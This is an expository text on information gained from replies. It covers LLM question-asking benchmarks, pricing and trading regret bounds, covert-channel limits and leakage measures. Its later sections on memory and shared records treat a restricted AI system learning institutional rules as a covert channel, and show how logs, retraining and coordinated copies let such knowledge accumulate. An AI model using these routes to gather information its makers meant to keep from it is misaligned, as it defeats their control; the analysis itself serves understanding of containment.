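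Much of the inefficiency comes from how models keep track of the possibilities. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) gave models 20 questions to identify animals, celebrities or objects without a list of candidates. Twenty answers can separate over a million targets, but GPT-4o identified only 45% of the animals when simply told to ask informative questions. It identified 93% with the BED-LLM procedure, in which the model lists possible targets, discards any that contradict earlier answers, and then proposes several questions. The procedure selects the question with the highest expected information gain.

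Across all models and categories, the procedure raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. Both the list and the calculation mattered. When Choudhury and colleagues stopped removing contradictory targets, GPT-4o's score on animals fell to 25%, below its score with plain prompting. When they kept the list but had the model choose among the proposed questions without the calculation, it scored 70%.

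Newer models can come very close to the bound for a single question but still lose games through occasional errors. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, gave six frontier models between 4 and 1,024 short encyclopedia texts and exactly log₂ N questions to find the right one, so a single poor question or wrong answer could lose the game. A second copy of the same model, which saw only the target text, answered the questions.

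| Model | Estimated information from the opening question (bits) | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.00 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.98 | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.93 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.00 | 72% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.99 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.76 | 41% |

With 1,024 texts and ten questions, the five leading models won 55% of their games. Each extra question reduced their win rate by about 7%. The estimates in the table come from how often the answer was yes, so they reflect the answering copy as well as the questioner. Most of Opus 5's errors were wrong answers, usually a "no" about something stated in the text, so poor questions don't fully explain its low figure. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes split the texts by the first letter of their titles, which can divide them nearly in half. An applicant can rarely split a set of building rules so conveniently.

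Models also misjudge how much they still need to find out. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models logic problems with facts missing. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number of missing facts over four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking before they had enough information. In Twenty Questions, their early questions eliminated most candidates, but their later ones separated the remaining few poorly.

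In all these games the target is an object, a text or a missing fact. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested something closer to an office's hidden rule. They gave 11 models three numbers that satisfied a rule and let them propose further triples, answering yes or no to each. The models tended to propose triples that fitted their current guess. If the guess is "increasing even numbers" and the rule is "increasing numbers", every such triple gets a yes, so the answers never show that the guess is wrong. The applicant that includes a fire rating in every design makes the same mistake by never submitting a design without one.

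Models that tested triples they expected to fail found the rule more often. Among models that reason before answering, prompts that encouraged such tests raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These tests are not always better, because when the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can expose the error.

In richer hidden-rule games, much of the difficulty lies in discovering the rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 text games whose rules and goals the player must work out by experiment. Opus 5, the strongest model tested on the full set, won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules and 69 with a short description of them, so it could apply nearly all the rules it had failed to find.

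In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved discovery by having the model write its theory of each game as a program. Their software runs the program against every past observation and reports any mismatch, which serves the same purpose as discarding contradictory targets in BED-LLM. They tested it on the 21 public DiG-bench games. In one, the player first submits strings to learn whether they satisfy a hidden rule, then loses a life for each new string it classifies wrongly. GPT-6 Astra won 11, 16 and 19 games at three levels of reasoning effort without the software, and 19, 20 and 21 with it. At the lowest level, the software also reduced lives lost from 96 to 34.

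## Offers, prices and orders in firms and markets

A seller who wants to find out what a buyer will pay usually has to give up some revenue to do so. Suppose a supplier offers one machine part a week to the same factory, which buys whenever the price is no higher than its secret limit. The limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. Ten offers find it by halving, as in the search for a minimum handrail height. If the limit is $700, the search runs like this:

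| Offer | Factory's reply | Cost to the supplier | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $513 | Accepts | $187 | 513 to 1,024 |
| $769 | Refuses | $700 | 513 to 768 |
| $641 | Accepts | $59 | 641 to 768 |
| $705 | Refuses | $700 | 641 to 704 |
| $673 | Accepts | $27 | 673 to 704 |
| $689 | Accepts | $11 | 689 to 704 |
| $697 | Accepts | $3 | 697 to 704 |
| $701 | Refuses | $700 | 697 to 700 |
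| $699 | Accepts | $1 | 699 to 700 |
| $700 | Accepts | $0 | 700 |

Each refusal costs the supplier a $700 sale, and each acceptance costs it the difference between $700 and the accepted price. The total is the supplier's *regret*, which is the revenue from the best fixed price minus the revenue it earned. Here the regret is $2,388, including $2,100 from the three refusals. The search costs an average of $2,560 across all 1,024 possible limits, or $256 per bit.

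### Searching with fewer refusals

Halving the range makes refusals as likely as acceptances, although a refusal costs the seller far more. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton found a better rule in 2003. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2018) explains it. If prices are measured as fractions of the highest possible price, and the buyer's limit lies in a range of width Δ that starts at a, the seller offers about a + Δ².

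In the factory example, the supplier would still start at $513. It would then raise its price in steps of $256, $64, $4 and $1, moving to a smaller step whenever the remaining range was no wider than the current step. This search takes 15 offers on average instead of ten, so each reply gives 0.67 bits, but the average cost falls to about $2,000, or $200 per bit.

The cautious rule's advantage over halving grows with the number of sales, T. A seller needs to know the limit only to within 1/T of the highest price, because a smaller error costs less in total than one sale at that price. Halving takes log₂ T offers to get that close, and about half of them fail, so its regret grows in proportion to log T. Under the cautious rule, each step size leads to at most one refusal, which loses the seller at most 1. Before that refusal the buyer accepts fewer than 1/Δ offers, each losing the seller at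 most Δ, so together these also lose at most 1. The width shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, so the number of step sizes, and with it the regret, grows only as log log T. Over 65,536 sales, the cautious seller faces at most five refusals, while halving averages eight and can reach 16. Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no method can improve on the log log T growth rate.

The difference comes entirely from the high cost of refusals. Paes Leme and Schneider point out that if a seller who asked too much lost only the amount by which the price exceeded the buyer's value, halving would keep total regret below a constant. They also extend the cautious search to products that vary in d features, each with a fixed value to the buyer that the seller doesn't know. Regret still grows as log log T, multiplied by a factor that depends on d. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) applies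 the same search to sales with several possible buyers. If they all refuse, the seller loses a sale but squares the width of the remaining range, as in the one-buyer search.

### Many buyers with different limits

Kleinberg and Leighton's paper, *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, started the study of learning from posted prices, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. It also considers sellers who meet a new buyer each time. If the seller charges buyer t a price p, the revenue rₜ(p) is p if the buyer's limit is at least p, and 0 otherwise. With pₜ for the prices the seller actually charges, regret is

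Regret(T) = maxₚ E[Σ rₜ(p) − Σ rₜ(pₜ)],

where E denotes an average over chance and both sums run over all T buyers. The comparison is with the best single price, since no seller could know each buyer's limit in advance.

*Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet, 2018) summarises the results for random and adversarial limits. The last column below omits constant and logarithmic factors and gives regret in multiples of the highest price.

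| Buyers' limits | Regret grows as | For a million buyers |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | log log T | 4 |
| Random, with a smooth revenue curve | √T | 1,000 |
| Random, with no such assumption | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Adversarial (any sequence fixed in advance) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

If the most a buyer will pay is the same for everyone, one refusal rules out all higher prices. When this limit varies randomly between buyers, a refusal gives information about only one of them, so the seller has to estimate what share of buyers would accept each price. It takes about 1/ε² offers to tell apart two prices whose average revenue differs by ε. With T buyers, the seller therefore can't detect differences much smaller than 1/√T, and losing that much per buyer adds up to √T.

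This estimate assumes that revenue changes smoothly near the best price, so a price close to it loses little revenue. Kleinberg and Leighton's method then needs to try only about 16 prices for a million buyers. Without that assumption, a price slightly off the best one can lose many customers. If the seller tries K evenly spaced prices, it can lose T/K in revenue because the best price falls between two of them, and about √(KT) while learning which of the K prices is best. The two losses are equal when K = T^(1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). If the sequence of buyers is adversarial, early replies may also not help predict later ones, so the seller has to keep experimenting throughout.

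Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet studied buyers who fall into a few types, each with its own maximum price. Their proof that regret can still grow as √T uses two markets that look identical at the usual price. Suppose half of all buyers in both markets would pay $50, which brings in $25 per buyer on average. Cutting the price to $45 would bring in $22.50 per buyer in a market where nobody else would buy, but $27 in one where another 10% of all buyers would.

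A seller who always charges $50 learns nothing about which market it is in, however many parts it sells. If the two markets are equally likely, each offer at $45 gives only 0.007 bits of information, so the seller needs well over a hundred such offers to be sure. In the first market, each $45 offer loses $2.50 on average. A system that optimizes only for its next sale will stay at $50.

### What a broker can see

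A broker sets prices for a seller, who will take no less than S, and a buyer, who will pay no more than B. At a single price p, they trade if S ≤ p ≤ B, and the trade creates a gain of B − S. After each attempt, the broker might learn S and B, only each side's yes or no, or only whether a trade took place. *Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) compares the first two cases for a broker who must post the same price to both sides.

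With random pairs of traders, regret grows as √T if the broker sees both valuations. If it sees only each side's yes or no, even a completed trade leaves its gain unknown, because the broker doesn't learn B or S. The broker can still estimate the average gain if the two valuations are independent, since it then equals

P(S ≤ p) · E[max(B − p, 0)] + P(B ≥ p) · E[max(p − S, 0)].

Posting p repeatedly reveals the two probabilities, while posting random prices across the whole range reveals the two averages for every p at once. Regret then grows as T^(2/3) if the valuations are also not too concentrated at particular prices.

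If either condition fails, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the broker may keep losing a fixed share of the gains indefinitely. If the valuations depend on each other, two markets with different best prices can give the same replies. Concentrated valuations create another problem. Suppose half of all sellers will take any price and half want at least $50, while half of all buyers will pay exactly $50 and half will pay $100. A price of $50 always leads to a trade, but $49.99 or $50.01 loses a quarter of the total gain. If prices could be any real number, a broker could get ever closer to $50 without finding it, but the search is finite when prices are in whole cents.

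A broker has more options if it can post different prices to the two sides and use profits from some trades to subsidise others. The table gives growth rates for random pairs whose valuations may be related, when the broker must at least break even overall.

| What the broker sees | Regret grows as | For a million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both valuations | √T | 1,000 |
| One valuation, and whether they traded | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
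| Each side's yes or no | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| Only whether they traded | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that no broker can beat the T^(3/4) regret rate when valuations are related, though T^(2/3) is possible when they are independent. Jin (2026) showed in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback* that a broker who sees one valuation can achieve T^(2/3) even when an adversary chooses the valuations. Jin's examples include government procurement, where the agency's budget is public but suppliers reveal their costs only by taking part or staying away. An AI system that buys for a firm has similar information, namely its own limit and whether the supplier accepts.

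Learning which side refused provides more bits but doesn't change the growth rate. If each side has an independent 50% chance of accepting, their two answers carry 2 bits, while learning only whether they traded carries 0.81. *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) shows how a broker can work out which side refused when it already has a range for each valuation. It offers one side a price that side is sure to accept, so any refusal must come from the other. This sometimes means arranging a trade that loses money. An applicant does much the same when it tests one building requirement at a time and meets all the others.

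An adversarial sequence of valuations can prevent a broker who must use a single price from approaching the gain from the best fixed price, even if the broker sees both valuations. *An α-regret analysis of Adversarial Bilateral Trade* (2022) sets a lower target of half that gain. Against this target, regret grows as √T for a broker who sees both valuations. A broker who sees only whether a trade took place can limit regret to T^(3/4), but needs two prices.

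### Orders that return a quantity

A stock order can return a number instead of a yes or no. A *dark pool* is a trading venue that hides the orders waiting in it, so that large traders can buy or sell without moving the market price. If a trader sends an order for v shares and the pool has s available, the trader gets the smaller of the two. A partial fill reveals s exactly, but a full fill shows only that s was at least v, which statisticians call a *censored* observation.

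Suppose a pool is equally likely to have any number of shares from 0 to 1,023. If a trader orders 512 shares, the number filled gives 5.5 bits of information on average about the pool's size, whereas learning only whether the pool could fill the whole order would give 1 bit. An order for 1,023 shares reveals all 10 bits, but it ties up shares that the trader could have sent elsewhere.

*Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem* (Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for dividing an order among several dark pools. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which estimates the chance that a pool will supply each further share only from orders large enough to test it. Averaging past fills would underestimate what a pool can supply, because a completely filled order doesn't show whether more shares were available.

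Suppose a trader sent a pool ten orders for 100 shares, of which four were filled, and ten orders for 200 shares, of which three were filled completely, two were filled for 100 shares and five were not filled at all. The pool had at least 100 shares available for 9 of the 20 orders. Of the five larger orders that got at least 100 shares, three got the full 200. The estimated chance that 200 shares are available is therefore 9/20 × 3/5, or 27%.

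The method assigns each share to the pool most likely to fill it, then updates its estimates from the results. It deliberately overestimates the chance of filling the first quantity for which it lacks good data, so that a few poor fills don't stop it from testing a pool further. Ganchev and colleagues proved that it comes close to the best possible division of shares after a reasonable number of orders, assuming that the shares available in each pool vary randomly and independently over time.

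The data came from a large US broker and covered 12 stocks in four dark pools over 30 trading days, with about 1,200 orders for each combination of stock and pool. The median order was for 1,000 shares. The pools returned nothing for 84% of orders and filled 11% completely, leaving about 5% partly filled. Learning whether an order got any shares therefore gave only 0.63 bits of information on average. The best model of the data combined a separate probability for an empty pool with a distribution that allowed for occasional very large quantities. It predicted new orders best for 28 of the 48 combinations.

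These records couldn't show what a different order would have returned, so Ganchev and colleagues built a simulator from the fitted models. Over 2,000 rounds, their method came close to the ideal division for all 12 stocks. A simpler method, which recorded only whether a pool had returned any shares, did worse overall, and for some stocks its results got worse with experience. It failed when a pool was often empty but occasionally had many shares, because it ignored the quantities. The comparison favours the more elaborate method because that method assumed the same type of distribution that the simulator used.

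Real pools may also not fit the theory's assumptions. Agarwal (2010), in *Optimal Allocation Strategies for the Dark Pool Problem*, notes that large traders spread their orders across many pools, so the quantities available tend to rise and fall together. Agarwal's method does not assume random, independent supply and still has an optimal regret guarantee.

### Trading bits for regret

Sellers and traders can also get information without making offers, for instance by buying a market report. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, calculated how much regret such information can save. Their learner repeatedly chooses among K options with uncertain rewards, such as eight suppliers of varying reliability. Identifying the best of eight takes at most 3 bits. If the learner gathers no more than b bits about which option is best, its worst-case regret over T rounds is at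 least in proportion to

√(KT · log₂ K / b).

A learner limited to 0.75 bits therefore has twice the minimum regret of one that can gather all 3 bits. With no information, regret grows in proportion to T. Shufaro and colleagues also proved an upper bound on regret for a standard learning method. This bound is √(log₂ K) times the lower bound, or about 1.7 times for eight options. The formulas therefore show approximately how regret changes with the number of bits a learner can gather.

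In a simulation with eight options, one of which gave a reward 55% of the time and the others 45%, methods that gathered information faster had less regret. Shufaro and colleagues then applied the idea to multiple-choice questions, which a small language model could either answer or send to a larger one, with a penalty of a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. They used the small model's probabilities for the four answers to estimate, in bits, when the larger model would help. With Gemma 2B as the small model, sending half of the questions this way gave a regret of 38 over 200 questions, compared with 44.5 when they chose the questions at random. When they sent 90%, the figures were 26 and 27, a difference within the margin of error.

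The theory assumes that outside information is available regardless of the learner's earlier actions. Shufaro and colleagues acknowledge that those actions may change the information's quality or cost. In a market, a supplier's earlier offers may also change how willing a buyer is to reveal anything.

### Buyers who expect to be studied

A buyer who appears only once has no reason to refuse a price below its limit, because refusing can't get it a lower price later. The factory buys every week, so it can gain by pretending that its limit is lower. Suppose its limit is still $700, but it refuses every price above $100. The supplier, which halves the range of possible limits with each offer, tries $513, $257 and $129. The factory refuses all three, then accepts the fourth offer, $65, and gains $635. If it had answered honestly, it would have gained only $246 from the supplier's first four offers.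 After ten offers the supplier concludes that the limit is $100. It has received ten bits about the false limit, but none about the real one if the factory chose the false limit independently of the real one.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this problem in online advertising, where one advertiser may bid for thousands of spaces a day and often has no rival. They cite earlier evidence that advertisers in search auctions behaved strategically. Their measure, *strategic regret*, compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. Ordinary regret would not reveal the factory's deception, because $100 is the best fixed price against a buyer who refuses anything higher.

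The result depends on the buyer's patience. If a buyer values each week's gain at 99% of the previous week's, all its future gains together count as at most 100 weeks at full value, a total called the buyer's horizon, H. Amin and colleagues proved that for any pricing method, some buyers cause a strategic regret of at least H/12 times the highest price. For a perfectly patient buyer, H equals the number of sales, so the seller can lose a fixed share of revenue indefinitely.

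A seller can still learn the most a patient buyer will pay by committing to charge random prices whatever the buyer does. The buyer then has no reason to lie, so its answers soon reveal its limit. But if the seller uses that knowledge to set prices, the buyer has a reason to lie again.

Impatient buyers are easier to deal with. One of Amin and colleagues' methods starts at the highest price and lowers it slightly after each refusal. Over 10,000 sales, each cut is about 1%, so a false refusal gains the buyer little. For a buyer with a fixed limit, strategic regret then grows no faster than H√T. Another method, for buyers whose valuations vary, tests each price for a set period and then charges the most profitable one. A longer test improves the seller's estimates and discourages lying, because a lying buyer has to turn down more good offers. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization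 in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proved that methods that only ever lower the price cannot beat √T. They also designed a method that discourages false refusals and comes within a factor of about log T of the best possible result.

Buyers can also distort price experiments by waiting. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) models a shop that alternates between its usual price and discounts to measure demand. Customers who expect a discount may put off buying, so a refusal at the usual price can reflect that expectation more than what they would otherwise pay.

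A seller can use the price-lowering method without knowing how patient the buyer is, because the size of each reduction depends only on the planned number of sales. The makers of a domain-restricted system could build the method into its pricing without adding a model of the buyer, but it protects revenue only if the buyer is impatient enough. With a halving search, the system would wrongly record the factory's limit as $100, and every reply in its log would be consistent with that figure.

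## Adding up replies over months and years

The supplier in the last example could make ten offers in ten weeks. A company that sent a drug regulator one application at a time, and waited ten months for each verdict, would need more than eight years to get ten replies. How fast an applicant can learn a rule therefore depends on both how long replies take and how much information they contain. Computer security researchers face a similar question when they decide how fast a system may leak data before anyone has to fix it.

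### Limits for secure computers

In his work on the confinement problem, Lampson proposed limiting the capacity of leaks that were too hard to close. The US Department of Defense later put numbers on such limits in its criteria for secure computers, often called the Orange Book. The criteria came out in 1983 and became a departmental standard in 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993).

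One chapter of the criteria, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes rates above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally output it. The guideline accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because removing them can be expensive and slow the computer. Where a channel may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, it recommends that the system be able to record the channel's use so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

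These limits suit computers that hold large files. A channel that leaks 1 bit per second leaks 86,400 bits a day, enough to send the permit office's 20-bit rule 4,320 times.

The National Computer Security Center also explains that whether a channel counts as covert depends on the security policy. One policy may forbid all communication between two programs, which makes every message between them illicit, while another may allow messages in one direction. A permit office normally has no policy against applicants learning from its verdicts. The makers of a domain-restricted system may have a policy against the system learning from them, if they want it to hold no information about institutions. Under that policy, a routine verdict can be a leak even though nobody at the office is trying to send anything.

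### Capacity per unit of time

When replies take different lengths of time, the fastest way to learn may not be the one that takes the fewest submissions. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the capacity per unit of time as

C = max I(X;Y) / E(T),

where X is the channel's input, Y is its output and E(T) is the average time per use. The maximum is over all possible probabilities of the inputs. They also object to the guideline's habit of calling this quantity "bandwidth", which in communication engineering means the range of frequencies a signal occupies.

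Suppose an office makes no errors, approves designs in one month and rejects them in three, and an applicant files one design at a time. If a design has an even chance of approval, the reply gives 1 bit of information and takes two months on average, or 0.5 bits per month. If the chance is 68%, the reply gives only 0.90 bits but takes 1.64 months on average, or 0.55 bits per month, which is the highest possible rate. An applicant who wants to learn as much as possible per month should therefore choose slightly safer designs than one who wants to learn as much as possible per submission.

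To bound what a whole series of replies can reveal, start from the fact that the gains from successive replies add up to the total gain. With h for the submissions and replies before each step,

I(R;Y₁,…,Yₙ) = Σ I(R;Yᵢ|xᵢ,h) ≤ C₁ + … + Cₙ,

where Cᵢ is the capacity of the i-th reply. This holds even if the applicant chooses each submission after studying the earlier replies. Those replies change what the applicant believes about the rule, but capacity is already the maximum over all possible beliefs, so no clever choice can push a single term above it.

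The bound assumes that each reply depends only on the rule, the current submission and randomness that is independent for each reply. Suppose instead that an office stamps its decisions red or blue and tosses a coin each morning to decide which colour means approval. One stamp on its own reveals nothing, so its capacity is zero. But if an applicant files a second design that day and it is sure to pass, its stamp shows which colour means approval, and the applicant can then read the verdict on the first design. The two stamps together give up to 1 bit, although their separate capacities add up to zero. The looser limit of n bits for n stamps still holds, because each stamp has only two possible colours.

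### Rates for four institutions

The table gives rough rates for yes-or-no replies, assuming each carries one full bit, the maximum. The reply times are also assumed. The first three rows are calculated for an applicant with only one submission pending at a time, and the last for a trading firm that sends orders continuously for 6.5 hours a day, 252 days a year.

| Institution | Assumed pace | Bits per second | Bits per year |
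|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulator | One verdict in ten months | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 |
| Permit office | One verdict in 60 days | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| Supplier | One answer a week | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 52 |
| Exchange | 1,000 order results a second | 1,000 | 6 billion |

The exchange exceeds the guideline's "high" mark tenfold, and no other rate comes near the guideline's limits. Its true rate would be lower, because many order results are predictable and successive ones tend to repeat the same information. The permit office's rate is about five million times lower than the 1 bit per second that the guideline accepts. Even if the office sent a letter with written reasons that revealed all 20 bits of the rule after 60 days, its rate would be about 260,000 times lower than the accepted one.

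### Short messages through slow channels

A low rate offers little protection when the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang show this with a channel that makes no errors but slows down with use. The first bit takes 1 tick, the second takes 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8, so a four-bit message takes 15 ticks and an n-bit message takes 2ⁿ − 1. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the channel's capacity is zero. It can still deliver any message to someone willing to wait. The permit office's 20-bit rule would take 1,048,575 ticks, which is 12 days if a tick is a second and nearly 2,900 years if it is a day.

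Another of their examples, a channel that delivers 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, also has zero capacity. An office would behave like this if it gave each new applicant its full checklist once and then answered everything with the same form letter. Its long-run rate would be zero, but every applicant would know the rule from the start.

Capacity describes long messages sent over long periods. For short ones, Moskowitz and Kang propose a *small message criterion*, which specifies how much leakage a system's owner will tolerate, based on the message's length in bits, the time it takes to get through, and its fidelity (how accurately it arrives). They do not recommend particular values, but they suggest a tighter criterion for more sensitive secrets.

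For the permit office the message is 20 bits long. If fidelity means the chance of getting the entire rule right, the plans from the section on query complexity give these combinations when the applicant waits 60 days for each verdict before filing again:

| Clerical errors | Plan | Time | Chance of getting the whole rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First 10 test designs | 1.6 years | 0.1% |
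| None | First 18 test designs | 3.0 years | 25% |
| None | All 20 test designs | 3.3 years | 100% |
| 10% | All 20, once each | 3.3 years | 12% |
| 10% | Refile until one verdict leads by three | 12 years on average | 97% |
| 10% | All 20, seven times each | 23 years | 95% |

Anyone who needed to keep the rule from this applicant for 18 months could tolerate the channel, but over five years they could tolerate it only if the clerks made mistakes. Whether the channel is tolerable also depends on how one measures fidelity. After ten error-free verdicts, the applicant has almost no chance of guessing the whole rule but will get 15 of the 20 requirements right on average, ten from the verdicts and five by luck.

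### The chance of a correct guess

The 12% in the table is much higher than the average information would suggest. With 10% clerical error, 20 verdicts provide 10.6 bits about the rule and leave 9.4 bits of uncertainty. If that uncertainty were spread evenly over about 670 rules, a guess would be right one time in 670. The actual chance is about 80 times higher because the rules are far from equally likely. The rule that agrees with all 20 verdicts has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the other 88% is spread over more than a million alternatives. Entropy is an average over all the rules, so the many unlikely ones keep it high.

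Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, therefore measures uncertainty by the probability of the best single guess. For a rule R that takes the value r with probability p(r), the *min-entropy* is

H∞(R) = −log₂ max p(r).

It equals ordinary entropy when all possibilities are equally likely and is lower otherwise. In the example it falls from 20 bits to 3.0, which corresponds to the 12% chance.

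Min-entropy can also be low before the first reply. Suppose half of all permit offices copy a model code word for word, and the rest are equally likely to have any other set of the 20 requirements. The entropy of an unfamiliar office's rule is then 11 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an applicant who guesses the model code will be right half the time.

Maximal leakage, which appeared earlier as the largest factor by which a reply can improve a guess, has a simple formula. Issa and colleagues prove that for a reply Y about a rule R it is

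L = log₂ Σ max P(y|r),

where the sum runs over the possible replies y and the maximum over the possible rules r. For a verdict with 10% error, each of the two outcomes has a highest probability of 0.9, so L is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.53 bits. The verdicts on the 20 test designs concern separate requirements, so their leakages add up to 17 bits. They can therefore multiply the chance of guessing the rule by at most 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Starting from one in 1,048,576, that gives 12% again. Wu and colleagues explain why the limit is exact here: it equals the guesser's actual gain whenever the secret is equally likely to take any of its values.

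The formula depends on which rules are possible but not on how likely each one is. That is useful when nobody knows what a system assumed about an office before its first submission.

Adding up the min-entropy leaked by single replies gives a safe upper limit on the total leakage, but that limit can be far too high. Smith compares a search by halving with a password check, which works like the office that accepts one design in a million. Suppose the secret is one of 2²⁰ equally likely values. With either method, the first yes-or-no answer doubles the chance of a correct guess, which is a leak of 1 bit. After k answers, halving can separate the possibilities into 2ᵏ groups, but password checking can separate them into only k + 1. Ten answers therefore improve the chance of a correct guess 1,024-fold for halving and 11-fold for the password check, although adding up 1 bit per answer gives a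 limit of 1,024-fold for both.

### Uncertainty left after n replies

One can plot the uncertainty left after each reply instead of calculating a single total. Köpf and Basin define this curve in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* for an attacker who questions a system about a secret key and always follows the best strategy. Each question divides the remaining keys into groups, and the answer shows which group contains the true key. In their example with four keys, each question can separate key 1 from the rest, key 4 from the rest, or keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4. The attacker can identify any key in two questions by first splitting the keys into pairs and then splitting the correct pair.

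The curve for the error-free permit office falls in a straight line from 20 bits to zero, one bit per verdict. The curve for the office that accepts one design in a million stays almost flat for hundreds of thousands of verdicts. Other curves drop steeply. In simulations of the arithmetic circuits that encryption programs use, Köpf and Basin found a case in which one timing measurement revealed part of the key and a second could reveal all the rest. They could test only very short keys, because the calculation lists every possible key.

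Backes and Köpf, in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, consider an attacker who can neither choose nor see the messages sent to a system and only observes how long it takes to respond. In a simulated encryption circuit, the first observation revealed almost half of the information about the key. Later observations added less and less, but enough of them still revealed the whole key. A common defence, which disguises the messages so that an attacker cannot exploit their content, slowed the leak but did not reduce its eventual size.

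An observer can never learn some secrets completely, however long they wait. Backes and Köpf prove that unlimited observations reveal only how often each possible observation occurs, so two secrets that produce the same frequencies can't be told apart. Suppose a city enforces some of 20 possible requirements, and each design submitted fails one of the 20, chosen at random. The city publishes its verdicts without saying which requirement each design failed. A reader can eventually work out from the share of rejections how many requirements are in force. On average, that provides 3.2 of the 20 bits needed to identify them, and the other 16.8 stay hidden no matter how many verdicts the city publishes. A reader who could also see the drawings would know which requirements are in force once the verdicts covered all 20.

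### Filing in parallel

The 20 test designs take 3.3 years if the applicant waits for each verdict before filing the next, but 60 days if the applicant files them all at once. Filing them together multiplies the information per day by 20 and leaves the information per submission unchanged. The rates in the table of institutions are for one submission at a time. An applicant can multiply those rates by keeping many submissions pending, unless the office limits how many are allowed.

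When the clerks make errors, an applicant has to choose between saving time and saving submissions. Filing seven copies of every test design on the first day takes 140 submissions and 60 days. Refiling each design only until one verdict leads by three takes about 75 submissions, but the applicant has to wait for each round's verdicts before deciding which designs to refile. Even if the applicant works on all 20 requirements at once, the slowest one needs seven or eight rounds on average, which takes about 15 months.

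### Memory and shared records

Replies add up only if they are stored. A system that carries s bits of notes from one submission to the next cannot hold more than s bits of information about the rule, however many verdicts it has received. If its makers erased everything after each verdict, it would start every design from its original assumptions and could learn and lose the same bit repeatedly.

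The permit office's entire rule takes up twenty bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, so any system that keeps a log has room for it. The record can also survive outside the system. If a builder uses the last approved stair as the template for the next one, the template shows which features the office has allowed the builder to leave out. Retraining the system on past designs and their verdicts could store the same information in its parameters.

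Copies of a system can share what they learn. If 20 builders each use one copy and every copy tests a different requirement, a shared log will contain the whole rule after 60 days, although each builder has filed only one test design. The bound on total information still applies, but to the replies to all the copies combined. If the copies don't coordinate and each picks a requirement at random, some will test the same one. On average, the first 20 verdicts will then cover about 13 requirements, and covering all 20 will take 72 submissions instead of 20.

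Pooling also helps when the offices differ, as long as their rules overlap. Suppose 50 cities each have 20 possible requirements, 15 from a shared state code and five local. Learning each city's rule separately takes 1,000 error-free verdicts. If the system knows which requirements are shared, a shared log needs only 265, with 15 for the state code and 250 for the local requirements. A builder who works in a single city would then have to contribute about five test designs instead of 20.

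### Faster review by software

Several governments are trying to shorten the wait for permits, some of them with AI. In June 2026 the UK government presented two AI tools meant to speed up planning applications in England (Eichler, 2026, *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*). *AI Tools Slash Housing Permit Delays in U.S. Cities* (MATR, 2026), a summary of an article by the news service Stateline, describes similar efforts in the United States. Honolulu's CivCheck software cut the median wait by 40% and the number of correction cycles from 3.4 to 1.4. Denver has approved a $4.6 million contract for a system that it hopes will raise the share of applications accepted in the first round from 37% to 80%.

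If Denver reaches its goal, the entropy of a first verdict will fall from 0.95 to 0.72 bits, based on the overall rate alone. Applicants won't necessarily learn less, because the software points out errors before the official decision. Much of the information moves from a few slow replies to a larger number of fast ones.

Los Angeles County has such a check for people rebuilding after a disaster. LA County (2025) invited residents to upload PDF drawings to a service by the company Archistar, which compares them with the rules and returns a report within ten business days. Residents can attach the report to their permit applications. Slides for an LA County workshop also advertise instant feedback, one technical review instead of three or more, and fully automatic approval in some cities. These are claims about Archistar's product, not results measured by the county. Faster permitting does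 not always depend on AI. Planetizen's *Pittsburg launches 'EZ permits,' aims for one-day turnaround for low-risk permits* (2026) describes a pilot "fast lane" within a wider effort to modernise the city's permitting.

If a verdict on each of the 20 test designs took as long as these services promise, the applicant could learn the rule much sooner, even filing one design at a time:

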